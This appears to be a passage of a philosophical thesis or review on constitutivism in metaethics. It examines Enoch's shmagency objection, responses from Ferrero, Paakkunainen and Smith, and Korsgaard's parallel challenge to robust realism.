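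Neither distinction determines where the answer gets its authority. Silverstein holds that because an agent asks the internal question from within the standpoint of agency, agency's constitutive norm determines the answer. Paakkunainen sees no reason to accept this. Exercising agency in looking for an answer doesn't show that only agency's standards could provide one, just as working from within the solar system doesn't limit astronomers to studying it. Silverstein's claim does follow if constitutivism is true, and he can use it to show that his theory accommodates internal questions. But a realist can ask the same questions and expect a different kind of answer, so Silverstein hasn't shown that an agent who leaves the source of the reason open is confused.

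### Is there anywhere to ask it from?

Ferrero makes the most sustained attempt to show that nobody could ask the external question. He argues that agency differs from games in two ways. The first is its jurisdiction. Anyone who plays chess, keeps a promise or runs a business is also exercising agency, and so is anyone who gives these things up. The second is what he calls closure. A chess player can put the game aside while she considers whether to continue it, but she can't put agency aside while she considers whether to remain an agent, because only agents can consider what to do. Ferrero later called this dialectical inescapability, to distinguish it from the claim that nobody can stop being an agent, which is false because people stop whenever they fall asleep.

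It follows, in his view, that the shmagent can't be what he claims to be. If he seriously asks for reasons and weighs the replies, he is already an agent and defers to the standards he says he doesn't care about. If he is indifferent to those standards, he isn't asking anything, and his words threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot's recital of them would. A person contemplating suicide isn't a shmagent either, because she is trying to find out whether she has a good enough reason to die.

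Enoch anticipated this kind of reply and suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly or under protest. A man forced at gunpoint to play chess, for example, might make only legal moves but have no interest in winning. Ferrero answers that this man is only pretending to play chess, in order to stay alive. People can go through the motions of chess because they can have other aims in doing so. But going through the motions of agency would itself be an intentional activity, and so a genuine exercise of agency.

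Paakkunainen's shmagent philosopher is a counterexample to this if a being that never acts can still think about purely theoretical questions. Ferrero could respond that inquiry involves a lot of action, such as choosing what to read and deciding whether to spend more time on an argument. A being that did none of this might have thoughts about agency, but it is hard to be confident that it would be asking for anything. Constitutivists would be unwise to let their theory depend on this dispute, which belongs to the philosophy of mind.

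Even if nobody can ask for a reason to be an agent from outside agency, this doesn't prove that agency's standards have authority. Ferrero says that his argument disarms the shmagent but doesn't refute him. He compares it with transcendental arguments, which try to show that a doubt is incoherent because anyone who raised it would have to accept what it calls into question. Barry Stroud pointed out in 1968 that such arguments tend to show only that people must believe something if they are to think at all, not that it is true. Ferrero isn't much troubled by this limitation, because he thinks it is already a strong result if no sceptic could persuade anyone who reasons properly. But an agent who can't help relying on certain standards can still wonder whether they deserve her reliance, without pretending to be anything other than an agent.

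### The sceptic about papers

In 2011 Enoch accused Ferrero and Velleman of the "mistake of the adversarial stance". He said they treated scepticism as a contest they would win if their opponent had no position to argue from. In his view, the sceptic is "the embodiment of a problem we face, because of our own commitments", and doesn't have to be a person with a position to defend.

He illustrates this with a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers, as opposed to books, is intellectually corrupting. Her conduct is hard to reconcile with her conclusion. But people who write papers and see nothing wrong with it can't dismiss her argument on those grounds. If it is sound, they are the ones with a problem. Paakkunainen adds that the argument would be just as good or bad if it appeared in a book, or if grains of sand happened to arrange themselves into its sentences.

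If Enoch is right about this, the debate over whether shmagents can speak was largely irrelevant, and many readers will feel that he should have said so sooner. Ferrero called the accusation "somewhat disingenuous" in 2018, because Enoch himself had given the shmagent a speech. But Enoch's 2006 paper had already described sceptical challenges as ways of highlighting tensions within our own commitments, and Ferrero quoted the remark in 2009 and agreed with it. Enoch and Ferrero share a view of what a serious sceptical challenge would be, but they disagree about whether Enoch has presented one.

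Ferrero argues that Enoch hasn't raised an internal challenge to agency. The philosopher who condemns papers does raise one for paper-writers, because his argument starts from things they care about, such as their intellectual integrity. According to Ferrero, Enoch offers no comparable argument that agents are committed to anything inconsistent with the authority of agency's standards. He shows only that constitutivists would have nothing to say to someone who stood outside agency, and no one can stand there. Agents can still ask whether to be agents, and Ferrero acknowledges that constitutivists may owe them an answer. But to turn that question into a challenge, critics would have to find an actual inconsistency that emerges when agents reflect on the standards of agency. Ferrero had put the burden of proof on the sceptic in 2009, and in 2018 he concluded that it had shifted to the critics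 once again.

He is too quick to say that Enoch has no internal argument. Agents who have never met a shmagent believe that the rules of a game don't by themselves give anyone a reason to follow them. If they also believe that agency's standards do give reasons, and that these standards are constitutive of agency as rules are of a game, they should be able to explain the difference. Paakkunainen reads this comparison as Enoch's real rationale for asking for a reason to be an agent. The tension between these beliefs is weaker than a contradiction, and pointing to a relevant difference would remove it. But the challenge is still internal, because it starts from the agents' own beliefs.

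### The grudging patriot

Ferrero points to closure as the difference. Enoch's other example in the 2011 paper is meant to show that differences of this kind are irrelevant. Enoch describes himself as a "latent and grudging patriot". He rejects patriotism on moral grounds and would argue against it, but flags and anthems still move him, and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He is fairly confident that he shouldn't care, and he has tried to stop but can't. If he asks why he should care about the tennis and someone answers "But you do care!", the answer is true but doesn't help him.

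The patriot example counts against constitutivists who treat the question about agency as moot. Katsafanas and Velleman have both suggested that if people have no alternative to a motive, it is pointless to ask whether they have reason to be moved by it. Ferrero sides with Enoch here. He points out that no motive is strictly unavoidable, since a person could remove it by brain surgery or by ending her life, and such drastic options are relevant when the question is whether to go on being an agent. A motive that persists may also lose some of its rational force if the person disapproves of it, as an addict may disapprove of a craving. It would be odd if all reasons for action came from an aim that people experienced as a compulsion.

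Ferrero doesn't accept that someone could be related to the whole of her agency as Enoch is to his patriotism. He can think of only two cases that come close. In one, a subject passively observes her own desires and movements, with no power to endorse or resist them. She isn't an agent, and questions about what to do don't arise for her. In the other, which Ferrero compares to a form of schizophrenia, a person disowns every motive she finds in herself. But she is still the one disowning them, and in that respect she is an agent and hasn't disowned her agency, so there is no position partly outside agency from which to ask the external question.

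This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the patriot's question made sense. He could criticise his patriotism by appealing to something outside it, his moral objections to nationalism. Ferrero thinks that, because of dialectical inescapability, an agent who asks about agency as a whole has no access to independent norms by which to judge whether to submit to the norms of agency. So her question, though intelligible, doesn't threaten the authority of the norms of agency.

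Ferrero argues that anyone who asks for reasons does so as an agent. But he also assumes that every reason an agent can recognise has its source in agency, which doesn't follow. Robust realists agree that only agents deliberate. They think that when an agent deliberates about whether to tread on a dog's tail, she takes account of a reason that doesn't depend on the nature of agency, and they would say the same of her deliberation about whether to remain an agent. They may be wrong, but the fact that she is exercising agency when she deliberates doesn't show that they are. Ruling out independent norms on these grounds would beg the question against realists, just as demanding an agency-independent reason begs it against constitutivists.

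### The reading that Enoch needs

The burden of proof depends on what each side is trying to prove. If Enoch claims that normativity can't come from the nature of agency, he must show that nothing about agency could give its standards authority. The comparison with games doesn't show this, and he conceded in 2011 that agency might be special. A constitutivist who claims to have found the source of all reasons for action must show that agency's standards do have authority. It isn't enough that nobody has found a contradiction in her view, because many false theories are consistent. Ferrero intends his argument about standpoints as a reply to those who think constitutivism is a non-starter, and it is a good one, but it gives no independent support to the claim that reasons come from agency.

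Enoch can't rely on demanding an agency-independent reason to be an agent. Constitutivists deny that there are such reasons, so he can't fault them for not producing one unless he has already shown that they need to. Asking for a reason by agency's own standards isn't enough either, because some constitutivists can provide one, and Silverstein gives a good account of why the others needn't worry if they can't. Enoch needs ordinary agents to ask whether they themselves have a reason, from any source, to be agents. This question doesn't presuppose realism or require shmagents to be possible or able to speak. Velleman and Silverstein can show that it is a bad question only by assuming that agency's standards settle every question about what to do.

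A constitutivist could answer this request by saying that there is a reason to be an agent, that there isn't, or that it depends on the circumstances, so the request alone isn't an objection to her view. To make it one, Enoch has to add that agency's standards would have no authority unless there were a reason to be an agent. If he says this because he thinks that no constitutive standard could have authority of its own, he is assuming that constitutivism is false. If he says it because of what happens in games, he isn't begging the question, but he is only generalising from enterprises that people can step outside to agency, which, as Ferrero argues, they can't step outside while deciding what to do.

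## Whether agency can ground reasons without a reason to be an agent

Enoch needs the premise that the standards of agency have no authority over people who have no reason to be agents. Paakkunainen rejects it. Unlike Velleman and Silverstein, she thinks anyone can intelligibly ask for a reason to be an agent, even from outside agency, but she doesn't think constitutivists need an answer. Constitutivists claim that facts about agency ground the reasons people have for ordinary actions, such as keeping a promise or taking an umbrella. In her view, this could be true even if nobody had any reason to be an agent.

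### A reason that wouldn't help

Paakkunainen begins by arguing that a reason to be an agent would not help constitutivists show how agency grounds reasons. If this reason didn't come from the constitutive features of agency, constitutivists couldn't build their theory on it, because they want to explain reasons at the most basic level without relying on any that come from elsewhere. If it did come from those features, they would have to explain how agency grounds it, but they already faced that task with every other reason. And if having a reason to be an agent wouldn't help constitutivists, she argues, it is hard to see why lacking one should hinder them.

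The dilemma is convincing, and Enoch uses a very similar one in the last step of his own argument. Paakkunainen's inference from it is less secure. Constitutivists are in effect committed to grounding reasons in agency without a prior reason to be an agent. Such a reason would therefore not help them, but it may still be true that agency can't ground reasons without one. Enoch thinks they will fail, because he thinks constitutive standards get their authority only from a prior reason to obey them, and the dilemma doesn't show that he is wrong.

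### Red things and reasons

Paakkunainen's better argument is about grounding in general. A hundred red objects are red because of how their surfaces reflect light, perhaps together with facts about typical viewers. Nothing in this explanation has to be red, and no other red object has to exist. A hundred balls are spherical because of how their particles are arranged, and the particles needn't be spherical. She thinks reasons could work the same way. Facts about the standards of agency could make a hundred considerations into reasons even if there were no other reasons, and so no reason to be an agent.

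Paakkunainen allows that some properties might be exceptions, but she can't easily think of any and asks her opponents to explain why being a reason would be one. Legal validity is a candidate. A parking regulation is valid because a statute allows the council to make it, and the statute is valid because of the constitution. Rules often get their authority from other rules in this way, which may be why people expect the standards of agency to need backing from somewhere else. On one common view, though, the chain ends with the most basic rules of a legal system, which are in force because officials accept and apply them, and no further law makes them valid. If so, even legal validity fits Paakkunainen's pattern.

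Realists have another reason to resist the analogy. Enoch finds normative facts "just too different" from other facts to consist in them. Someone who learns enough about light and eyes can see how reflectance gives rise to colour, even if the two seem unlike at first. Enoch would say that no amount of information about agents could explain in the same way why anyone ought to do anything.

How much this intuition should count depends partly on the explanations available. People once found it incredible that living things could consist entirely of lifeless matter, but changed their minds when they learned how cells work. Constitutivists have no comparable explanation yet, so a realist can reasonably remain unconvinced, though her intuition isn't proof that they will never find one.

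Even if the intuition is correct, and a normative fact always needs something normative among its grounds, this doesn't support the demand for a reason to be an agent. A woman's promise to return a book might give her a reason to return it only because of the general truth that promises give reasons. That truth is normative, but it isn't a reason for her to be someone who makes promises. A constitutivist would likewise need a general truth linking agency to reasons, perhaps that there is reason to do whatever is good as an exercise of agency. If nothing explained this truth, the constitutivist would have conceded a great deal to realism, but without appealing to a reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen's analogy can accommodate this point, since there is a general truth linking reflectance with colour that isn't itself red.

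Someone might object that this general truth is just the reason to be an agent, reworded. Paakkunainen herself treats a reason to be an agent as a prior reason to obey agency's standards, which sounds much like saying that people have reason to do what those standards favour. The two differ in the order of explanation. In Enoch's picture, particular reasons get their force from something that counts in favour of obeying the standards as a whole. According to the constitutivist, the standards give rise to particular reasons directly, and the claim that people have reason to obey the standards only generalises about those reasons.

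Constitutivists might also question whether they are deriving something normative from something non-normative. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism collapses into Aristotelianism with new terminology. If agency is a normative kind, as the title suggests, then calling something an agent already implies that it can be a good or bad one. Such standards alone don't provide reasons, even if they make agency seem closer to reasons. Toasters can also be good or bad as toasters, but that alone gives nobody a reason to do anything. Enoch doesn't find standards of this sort too different from the rest of nature.

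### The jewel thief

Paakkunainen doesn't claim to have shown that agency grounds reasons. Constitutivists still have to get from what is good as an exercise of agency to what people have normative reason to do. She uses the example of a jewel thief to show why this is difficult. A good jewel thief notices when the guards change shifts and which stones are easy to sell, and gives no weight to how much the owner loves her grandmother's necklace. By the standards of jewel theft, this is excellent deliberation. But people don't generally have reason to act as good jewel thieves do, and someone who thinks this way presumably isn't deliberating well overall. Constitutivists have to explain why there isn't a similar gap between deliberating well as an agent and simply deliberating well.

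Some critics think that no explanation is possible, because constitutive standards have only conceptual force. They determine what counts as an agent, just as the definition of a bachelor determines who counts as a bachelor, and that definition gives nobody a reason to marry or stay single. Stefano Bertea replies that a standard can be both conceptual and normative. The standards of agency apply to us because of the kind of creatures we are, which he thinks is compatible with their normative role in our practical lives.

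Bertea is right that a standard can have both a constitutive and a normative role. Some of the rules that determine whether a poem is a sonnet also guide the poet writing it. But the standards of jewel theft guide jewel thieves in the same way, and thieves criticise one another for falling short of them. If having a normative role means guiding people and giving them grounds for criticism, many standards without authority have one. If it means giving people real reasons, Bertea needs to argue that agency's standards do give such reasons, and showing that they could is not enough.

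Giving standards both roles can also cause trouble elsewhere in a theory. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* (Berdini 2019) argues that Korsgaard's constitutive norms are both descriptive and normative, and that this is in tension with Korsgaard's view that agents author their actions. Berdini discusses certain disorders of agency in which a person remains an agent although their individual actions lack the consistency, self-reflection and unity that Korsgaard requires. She responds by treating agency more thoroughly as a matter of degree. She also argues that agency necessarily involves social norms that are distinct from any norms of practical reasoning. If she is right about this, constitutivists may also have to explain which constitutive norms give people reasons and why, because it would be surprising if all these social norms did.

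### Smith's chain of analytic truths

Smith claims to derive reasons from agency in *The Magic of Constitutivism*, and so to show that it can be done. He relies on three claims that he takes to be analytic, or true because of what the words mean.

1. An agent has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would produce an outcome that is desirable relative to her.
2. An outcome is desirable relative to her just in case her ideal counterpart desires it.
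3. Her ideal counterpart is her counterpart who functions optimally as an agent.

The ideal counterpart is the agent herself as she would be if she had the relevant excellences. So an agent has a reason to do something if and only if it brings about an outcome that she would desire if she functioned optimally as an agent. Smith argues separately that all optimally functioning agents desire to help others have the capacities of agency and not to interfere with others' exercise of them. If he is right, everyone has a reason to help and not to interfere. He does not assume at any point that there is a reason to be an agent.

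Many realists would accept the link between reasons and desirability but explain it in the opposite direction. Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon think that to call something good is roughly to say that it has features that give people reasons to want, choose or protect it. In their view, things are desirable because there are reasons to desire them, so desirability can't explain what reasons are. Paakkunainen also observes that Smith's chain establishes only that facts about reasons and facts about ideal counterparts vary together. She thinks a good explanation would be that the facts about counterparts ground the facts about reasons, but Smith has to defend that explanation against Parfit's.

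Smith does so by asking what a reason for belief is. Parfit treats the concept of a reason as primitive, so that nothing further can explain it, which Smith finds incredible. Smith suggests that a fact is a reason to believe something if it is the sort of fact that could give a person knowledge of it. For example, wet pavements are a reason to believe that it has rained because someone could know from them that it has. If "reason" means the same thing for desires, reasons for desires should also be connected to truth. Smith proposes that a reason to desire something for its own sake is a consideration that supports the truth of the claim that it is good. This requires an account of goodness that doesn't mention reasons, which he finds in the desires of ideal counterparts.

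This is a serious argument, but it works only if knowledge can be explained without appealing to reasons. Whether someone knows that it has rained depends partly on which other possibilities she can properly ignore, such as a burst water main. Smith says that the norms of proper ignoring are semantic norms, which determine when a belief counts as knowledge. Parfit could answer that we can properly ignore a possibility when there is no good reason to take it seriously. If so, Smith has explained reasons by appealing to reasons.

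People often discover that something wasn't worth wanting once they know more about it, so it is natural to connect what is desirable with what an ideal counterpart desires. Smith thinks of the counterpart as an adviser rather than an example to follow. A man with a bad temper may have a reason to leave an argument early, and his ideal counterpart would advise him to go, even though the counterpart could stay calm and has no need to leave. But people are likely to accept this connection only if "ideal" means something like well informed and rational, since advice from a counterpart who was ideal in some other way might be worthless. For example, a burglar's counterpart who was ideal as a burglar would advise him on how to break in.

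Smith therefore depends heavily on the claim that functioning optimally as an agent makes a counterpart ideal in the relevant sense. He can't support this claim just by pointing out that agents belong to a kind with its own standards of excellence, because he uses burglars as an example of such a kind.

### Two kinds of ideal agent

In *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, Bukoski (2016) accuses Smith of using "ideal agent" in two senses. A kind-ideal agent excels by the constitutive standards of agency, whereas a rational-ideal agent is fully rational and so in the best position to decide what is desirable. Smith's earlier work was meant to show that a person's reasons depend on the desires of her rational-ideal counterpart, but his constitutivist arguments are about the desires of kind-ideal agents. His conclusion doesn't follow unless the two kinds of ideal agent are suitably connected,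 and Bukoski doubts that Smith can show that they always coincide. He also denies that Smith can apply his earlier argument to kind-ideal agents, because it depended on the desires of a rational-ideal agent being beyond rational criticism.

Lindeman replies that Smith needs to show only that a rational-ideal agent would have whatever desires a kind-ideal agent must have. The two counterparts can differ in their other desires. A kind-ideal agent might love fishing, for example, without this implying anything about anyone's reasons. Lindeman argues for the required link by asking why rational-ideal agents have to be well informed. An ignorant person who wants the right things does so by luck, and removing her dependence on luck makes her more rational. A well-informed person may also depend on luck if she has no desire to protect her capacity for knowledge, because the best way to get something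 she wants could be to damage her ability to form true beliefs, including beliefs about what is desirable. To remove this kind of luck, she must have the protective desires that Smith attributes to kind-ideal agents.

This is a good answer to the charge of equivocation, and it would not work for burglars, because an ideal burglar's desires do not protect anyone's judgement about what is worth wanting. But Lindeman's answer relies on Smith's theory that reasons depend on the desires of fully rational counterparts. She acknowledges this and does not argue for the theory. She sees Smith's use of an account of reasons that he defended independently as an advantage of his constitutivism.

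The advantage has looked smaller since Smith reconsidered that defence in 2024. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that ideal reasoners would all end up with the same desires about what matters for its own sake, but he now thinks the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises carefully. One becomes a utilitarian and the other a deontologist. To say which of them reasoned from credible premises, Smith would already have to know which desires ideal reasoners converge on. He still believes that what is desirable depends on the desires of ideal agents, but he now argues for this from the premise that agents belong to a kind with its own standards. The account of reasons on which Lindeman relied therefore no longer seems independent of the constitutivist argument it was supposed to support.

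The new version also risks circularity. Smith describes ideal agents as those who have and exercise, as robustly as possible, the capacity to do what they have normative reason to do. If reasons depend on what ideal agents desire, we seem to need to know what the reasons are before we can identify the ideal agents. Smith answers that his description provides a test for theories of reasons without assuming that any of them is correct. Whatever reasons turn out to be, it must be possible for an ideal agent to respond to them reliably in any circumstances. The test seems fair, but someone who thinks that agents by nature respond to independent reasons could also accept it. Smith needs a further argument to show that the ideal agents' desires make the reasons what they are.

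### Missiles, peaches and other people

Bukoski also doubts that ideal agents must have the desires that Smith gives them. According to Lindeman, he objects to two assumptions that he thinks Smith needs to get from agency to anything like morality. One is that an ideal agent has what it takes to remain ideal, as far as this is within her control. Bukoski points out that good things of other kinds don't always preserve themselves, since a good missile, for example, destroys itself when it reaches its target.

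Lindeman answers that even a missile has to preserve its heat-seeking system until it no longer needs it. How long a capacity should last depends on when the task it serves is complete. Some activities, such as telling a joke, have an end point, while others, such as spending time with friends, can stop but can't be completed. Lindeman thinks realising one's final desires is of the second sort. Eating a peach may end the desire for a peach, but people don't look after their families in order to be finished with it. If the task an agent's capacities serve is never complete, an ideal agent must always be equipped to preserve them.

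This seems right for the desires Lindeman has in mind. But Smith lets agents have final desires for anything, and someone might want only to see a particular cathedral completed. Once it was finished, her capacities would apparently have served their function. Lindeman could say that the function of agency is to realise whatever final desires the agent may come to have, not just her current ones. But it isn't obvious why an agent should have to preserve her capacities for the sake of desires she may never have, unless we already assume that ideal agents must be equipped to remain ideal.

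Smith's other disputed assumption is that an agent is related to other people much as she is to her future self. Bukoski thinks that, since other people are not her future self, Smith has either failed to justify this or assumed moral impartiality without saying so. Lindeman thinks Smith needs only a weaker assumption. An agent can't directly exercise her own future capacities or anyone else's, but she can affect both. She also depends on other people, as well as on her past self, to provide the resources she needs and not to obstruct her. Her future reasoning could turn out to depend on almost anyone, and even a very well-informed agent doesn't know the future. So she protects her own capacities most securely if she desires to help everyone and interfere with nobody.

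But remote possibilities can also count against such a policy. As Lindeman admits in a note, an agent who helps a stranger may be helping someone who will later obstruct her. Lindeman suggests that Smith might handle such cases by requiring agents to protect their capacities only as far as possible. However, if the aim is to keep one's own capacities intact, it isn't clear why a general desire to help would be safer than a more selective one.

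Smith also assumes that a more coherent psychology is a more ideal one. He treats this as obvious, and it may be, as a claim about what an ideal psychology is. The claim that coherence gives anyone reasons is more contentious. *Rationality, Shmationality* raises two shmagency objections to attempts to derive the authority of coherence requirements from the nature of agency. If those objections succeed, Smith can't take for granted that the desires that make an agent more coherent also give her reasons.

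### Because this is what "reason" means

*Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* (Enoch, 2020) argues that Smith's theory is as vulnerable to the shmagency objection as other forms of constitutivism. Lindeman, who read the chapter in manuscript, quotes Enoch as asking why we should care about the function of agency. Enoch says that anyone who feels the pull of this question shouldn't be happy with the answer "because this is what 'reason' means".

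Lindeman replies that Smith has to show only that the function of agency explains reasons that apply to everyone, not that we must care about that function. This is correct if Enoch is asking about motivation, since a reason can apply to someone who doesn't care about it. But Enoch may be asking whether the function of agency really gives us reasons. In that case Smith's derivation is the right sort of answer, though its strength depends on its premises.

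Lindeman doesn't see how Smith's strategy amounts to a linguistic solution to a substantive problem. But Smith invites that complaint by presenting his crucial premises as analytic. Enoch, Parfit and Scanlon use the word "reason" as competently as anyone, yet they don't accept that it refers to what optimally functioning agents desire. Their disagreement doesn't prove Smith wrong, because an analytic truth can be hard to recognise, as long definitions in mathematics sometimes are, but it does mean that he can't just appeal to what competent speakers find obvious.

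Smith now relies less on what words mean. In 1994 he thought that philosophers who gave other analyses of moral concepts must be mistaken about the concepts they used, but by 2024 he no longer thought he had to accuse them of this. He argues instead that anyone who grasps the basic structure of the world can think about morality in his way. Like Descartes, he starts with a person who wonders whether she can know anything by reflection alone. She wants an answer and believes that attending to the question will help her find one, so attending to it is an action. Smith concludes that if she has any thoughts with content at all, she is an agent in a world ordered by space, time and causation, and she is subject to moral requirements.

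Enoch can hardly dismiss this as a point about language, and he may well agree that anyone who asks a question is an agent. He can still ask why moral requirements follow. Causation is also part of the basic structure that Smith describes, but no reasons follow from the existence of causes. So being metaphysically basic isn't enough to give agency its authority, and Smith still has to rely on his claims about ideal agents.

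### Reasons and good deliberation

Paakkunainen offers her own derivation as a sketch of how constitutivists might succeed. It has four steps.

1. Normative reasons are considerations that good practical deliberation takes into account, and when they are decisive, a good deliberator acts on them.
2. Good practical deliberation just is deliberation that is good by the constitutive standards of agency.
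3. So normative reasons are considerations that deliberation takes into account when it is good by those standards.
4. The best explanation of this is that to be a reason is to be a premise in deliberation that is good by those standards.

Many philosophers who aren't constitutivists accept that good deliberation takes account of reasons, which seems close to common sense. There are awkward cases, such as surprise parties. The fact that a party he would love is waiting for him may be a reason for a man to go home, but he can't take it into account without spoiling the surprise. Smith is among those who reject this link between reasons and deliberation, which is one way Paakkunainen's proposal differs from his. She defends the link elsewhere, and she doesn't claim that it shows anything about agency.

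The jewel thief example threatens Paakkunainen's second step, since good deliberation by the standards of jewel theft isn't good deliberation overall. She suggests that constitutivists look for an account of agency that they can support without appealing to claims about reasons, then work out which considerations a good agent would take into account on that view and how much weight she would give them. If the results closely match our most important judgements about what reasons people have, the match is unlikely to be an accident, and the best explanation might be that deliberating well and deliberating well as an agent are the same thing. The standards of jewel theft would fail this test because they give no weight to the owner's loss.

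This proposal has the merit of not requiring anyone to be persuaded that being constitutive of something confers authority. It treats the claim about agency more like a scientific hypothesis, which people accept because it explains what they already have grounds to believe. But there could be other explanations for a match between agency and reasons. If agency consists in responding to independent reasons, good agents will of course respond to the right ones. Paakkunainen excludes this explanation by requiring that agency be explained first, without mentioning reasons. She leaves it to constitutivists to argue against other possibilities, such as a deity who arranged for agents and reasons to fit together, or an account on which agency and reasons each help to define the other.

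A more immediate difficulty is that people disagree about what reasons there are. Shinger and Shcanlon could apply Paakkunainen's test to the same account of agency and reach opposite verdicts, because each would compare it with different judgements. The test works best for judgements that almost everyone shares, such as that there is a reason not to torture a baby for fun. Those judgements could rule out many accounts of agency, including the simple one on which an agent does well by getting what she most wants. They probably couldn't be used to choose between accounts that differ about how much people owe to strangers. If constitutivists responded to a mismatch by revising the judgements, they would lose the evidence that the match was supposed to provide.

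Constitutivists who think that all reasons depend on desires could attempt a shorter derivation. Leffler, in *A Reason to Know* (2023), argues that desire-based theories of reasons are committed to a desire that everyone has, and that this desire gives everyone a reason to know their surroundings. He draws on Johann Gottlieb Fichte's thoughts about our need for security from powerful and unpredictable forces of nature. The conclusion is more plausible for being modest, but the argument will convince only people who already think that desires give reasons. Enoch doesn't accept that everyone would have a reason to count floor tiles if everyone were born wanting to, and he can say the same about a universal desire for security.

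### Whether the objection adds a hurdle

Paakkunainen denies that Enoch has given constitutivists anything further to prove. She is right that they don't need to find a reason to be an agent. None of the derivations above uses such a reason, and adding one wouldn't fix their weaknesses. For instance, it wouldn't show that Smith's two ideals coincide or make an account of agency match our judgements about reasons.

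Enoch's comparison with games nevertheless limits the explanations constitutivists can give, since a good explanation must not work equally well for chess, burglary or jewel theft. Smith, Lindeman and Paakkunainen try to meet this condition by adding a premise about reasons, either that they depend on the desires of an ideal counterpart or that good deliberation takes them into account. Adding such a premise is legitimate, since nobody could show that water is H₂O without some idea of what water is. But a realist can accept that good deliberators take account of reasons, and perhaps also that a fully rational counterpart would want what there is reason to want. She will deny that being good at deliberation, or fully rational, is the same as being good at agency. Constitutivists always had to show that it is, and so far they have outlined arguments for this but not completed one.

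## Whether robust realism can answer the same question

Korsgaard (1992) put a question much like Enoch's to realists before he challenged her constitutivism. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she complains that realists can't tell a doubter why the obligations they believe in should have any hold on him. If she is right, Enoch's robust realism has the same gap that he finds in constitutivism.

### Korsgaard's complaint

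The normative question is what justifies morality's claims on people. Korsgaard distinguishes it from the question of why people have moral practices at all. In the eighteenth century Bernard Mandeville suggested that politicians had invented virtue to make people easier to govern. That might be a good explanation of how morality arose, but nobody who believed it would give up what she most wanted for morality's sake. A person must be able to believe an answer to the normative question and still think she should make the sacrifice.

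Korsgaard shows how the question leads to a regress through Hobbes and Pufendorf, who thought that moral rules are obligatory only if a sovereign with the power to punish makes them law. In her example, a philosophy department can require its own students to take logic because it can refuse them a degree. It can't require students elsewhere to take logic, even if they have excellent reasons to. Samuel Clarke asked why anyone is obliged to obey the sovereign. If people must obey because they agreed to, they must already have been obliged to keep their agreements. If they must obey just because he can punish them, then anyone who gets away with a crime was never obliged not to commit it. Korsgaard concludes that authority can't come from mere power, and that if it comes from some normative consideration, people can ask where that consideration gets its authority.

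Korsgaard says that realists end this regress "by fiat". Clarke, Richard Price and later H. A. Prichard held that some actions are obligatory in themselves and that nothing further explains why. Korsgaard compares them to people who argue that God exists because something must exist necessarily. Hume objected that this argument doesn't rule out that the necessary being is matter, and that nobody has to accept that such a being exists. Similarly, realists see that obligations would need something intrinsically normative behind them, conclude that it exists, and identify it with the duties they already believed in. But a doubter is asking whether she has any duties and, if so, whether these are the ones.

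Korsgaard imagines a case in which morality requires someone to face death rather than do a certain thing. For example, a woman who will be shot unless she informs on an innocent neighbour might ask whether she really must refuse. According to Korsgaard, a realist can only tell her that she must, or review why morality requires it. Neither helps, because she knows what morality requires but doubts whether it binds her. Korsgaard adds that people believe in objective values because they are already confident that they have obligations, so appealing to those values can't restore the woman's confidence once she has lost it.

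This is a fair criticism of realists who offer their metaphysics as reassurance, but realists don't have to do that. A realist can tell the woman that an innocent man will die if she informs, which is her reason to refuse. The normative truth that his death counts against informing is not a second reason, and she doesn't need to hear about it, just as someone afraid to cross a bridge needs to hear about the steel and not about the nature of truth. She may still wonder whether the man's death is reason enough to refuse if she will die for it. The realist thinks this question has a true answer, which she can look for by thinking about what is at stake for each of them.

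Korsgaard partly anticipates this reply. She accepts that if "obligatory" applies only to what people really have to do, then asking whether an action is obligatory is the same as asking the normative question. But she objects that Prichard, who used the word this way, confused the normative question with the question of whether a moral concept applies. Enoch can avoid this confusion by starting with reasons, because a person can know that morality requires something and still ask whether she has reason to do it.

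Korsgaard accepts that normative questions have right answers, a view she calls procedural realism. Substantive realists, such as Enoch, add that our procedures for answering these questions are correct because they track truths that exist independently of the procedures. Korsgaard thinks this turns ethics into the application of a theory. In her view, people have normative concepts because they can step back from their beliefs and desires and have to decide what to do, not because they have noticed normative facts. She may be right about why people need these concepts, but this doesn't determine what makes judgements that use them true. People presumably have a concept of distance because they need to get about, but distances don't depend on that need.

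### Why care about an irreducibly normative property?

In 2017 Shamik Dasgupta argued that non-naturalist realists have a problem about authority. He supposes that goodness is a basic property, P, unlike any natural property. According to *A Critique of Dasgupta's Normative Argument Against Moral Non-Naturalism*, he then asks why anyone should promote P, claims there is no answer, and concludes that P can't be goodness even if it exists.

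We can ask the same question about the reasons that robust realism posits. Suppose someone who is about to tread on a dog's tail grants that avoiding it has some special, non-natural property but asks why she should care. It won't help to tell her that philosophers call this property "being favoured by a reason". Enoch's shmagent told Korsgaard to classify his movements as she liked, and this person can say the same to Enoch.

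The realist's best reply is that her question is either confused or already answered. If she wants a reason to do what she has most reason to do, she has one, because the dog's pain is a reason to keep off its tail. If she accepts that and still asks for a reason, it is unclear what she could be asking for. Korsgaard reports an early version of this reply from Prichard. He argued that if someone asks why she should do her duty, "because it is your duty" is circular and "because it will make you happy" is irrelevant, and he concluded that it was a mistake to ask.

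Prichard's argument is very similar to Enoch's dilemma about whether a reason to be an agent comes from inside or outside agency. Prichard blames the question, so Enoch needs to justify treating his own case differently and blaming the theory. The obvious justification is that "Why should I do what I have most reason to do?" already contains the notion of a reason, which leaves nothing further to ask. "Why should I do what is good as an exercise of agency?" doesn't contain that notion, so, like a question about good chess moves, it stays open until someone shows that being good in this way amounts to being favoured by reasons.

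This is a good justification, but Dasgupta's question doesn't contain the notion of a reason either. It is about a property described as basic and non-natural, and a property could be both and have no authority. Realists can avoid the question by describing the property only as the one that actions have when reasons favour them. *Robust Metanormative Realism* (Swaine-Jameson 2022) distinguishes formal from authoritative normativity and defends Enoch's view as a view about the authoritative kind. If authority is part of what realists mean from the beginning, nobody can grant that the truths they believe in exist and then ask whether those truths have authority.

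But this is what Korsgaard meant by fiat. Realists can close the question only because they have nothing to say about what authority consists in. Constitutivists try to say something informative about it, and people can always ask whether an informative claim is true. So leaving a question open does not count much against the constitutivists' answer, though they do need to give grounds for it.

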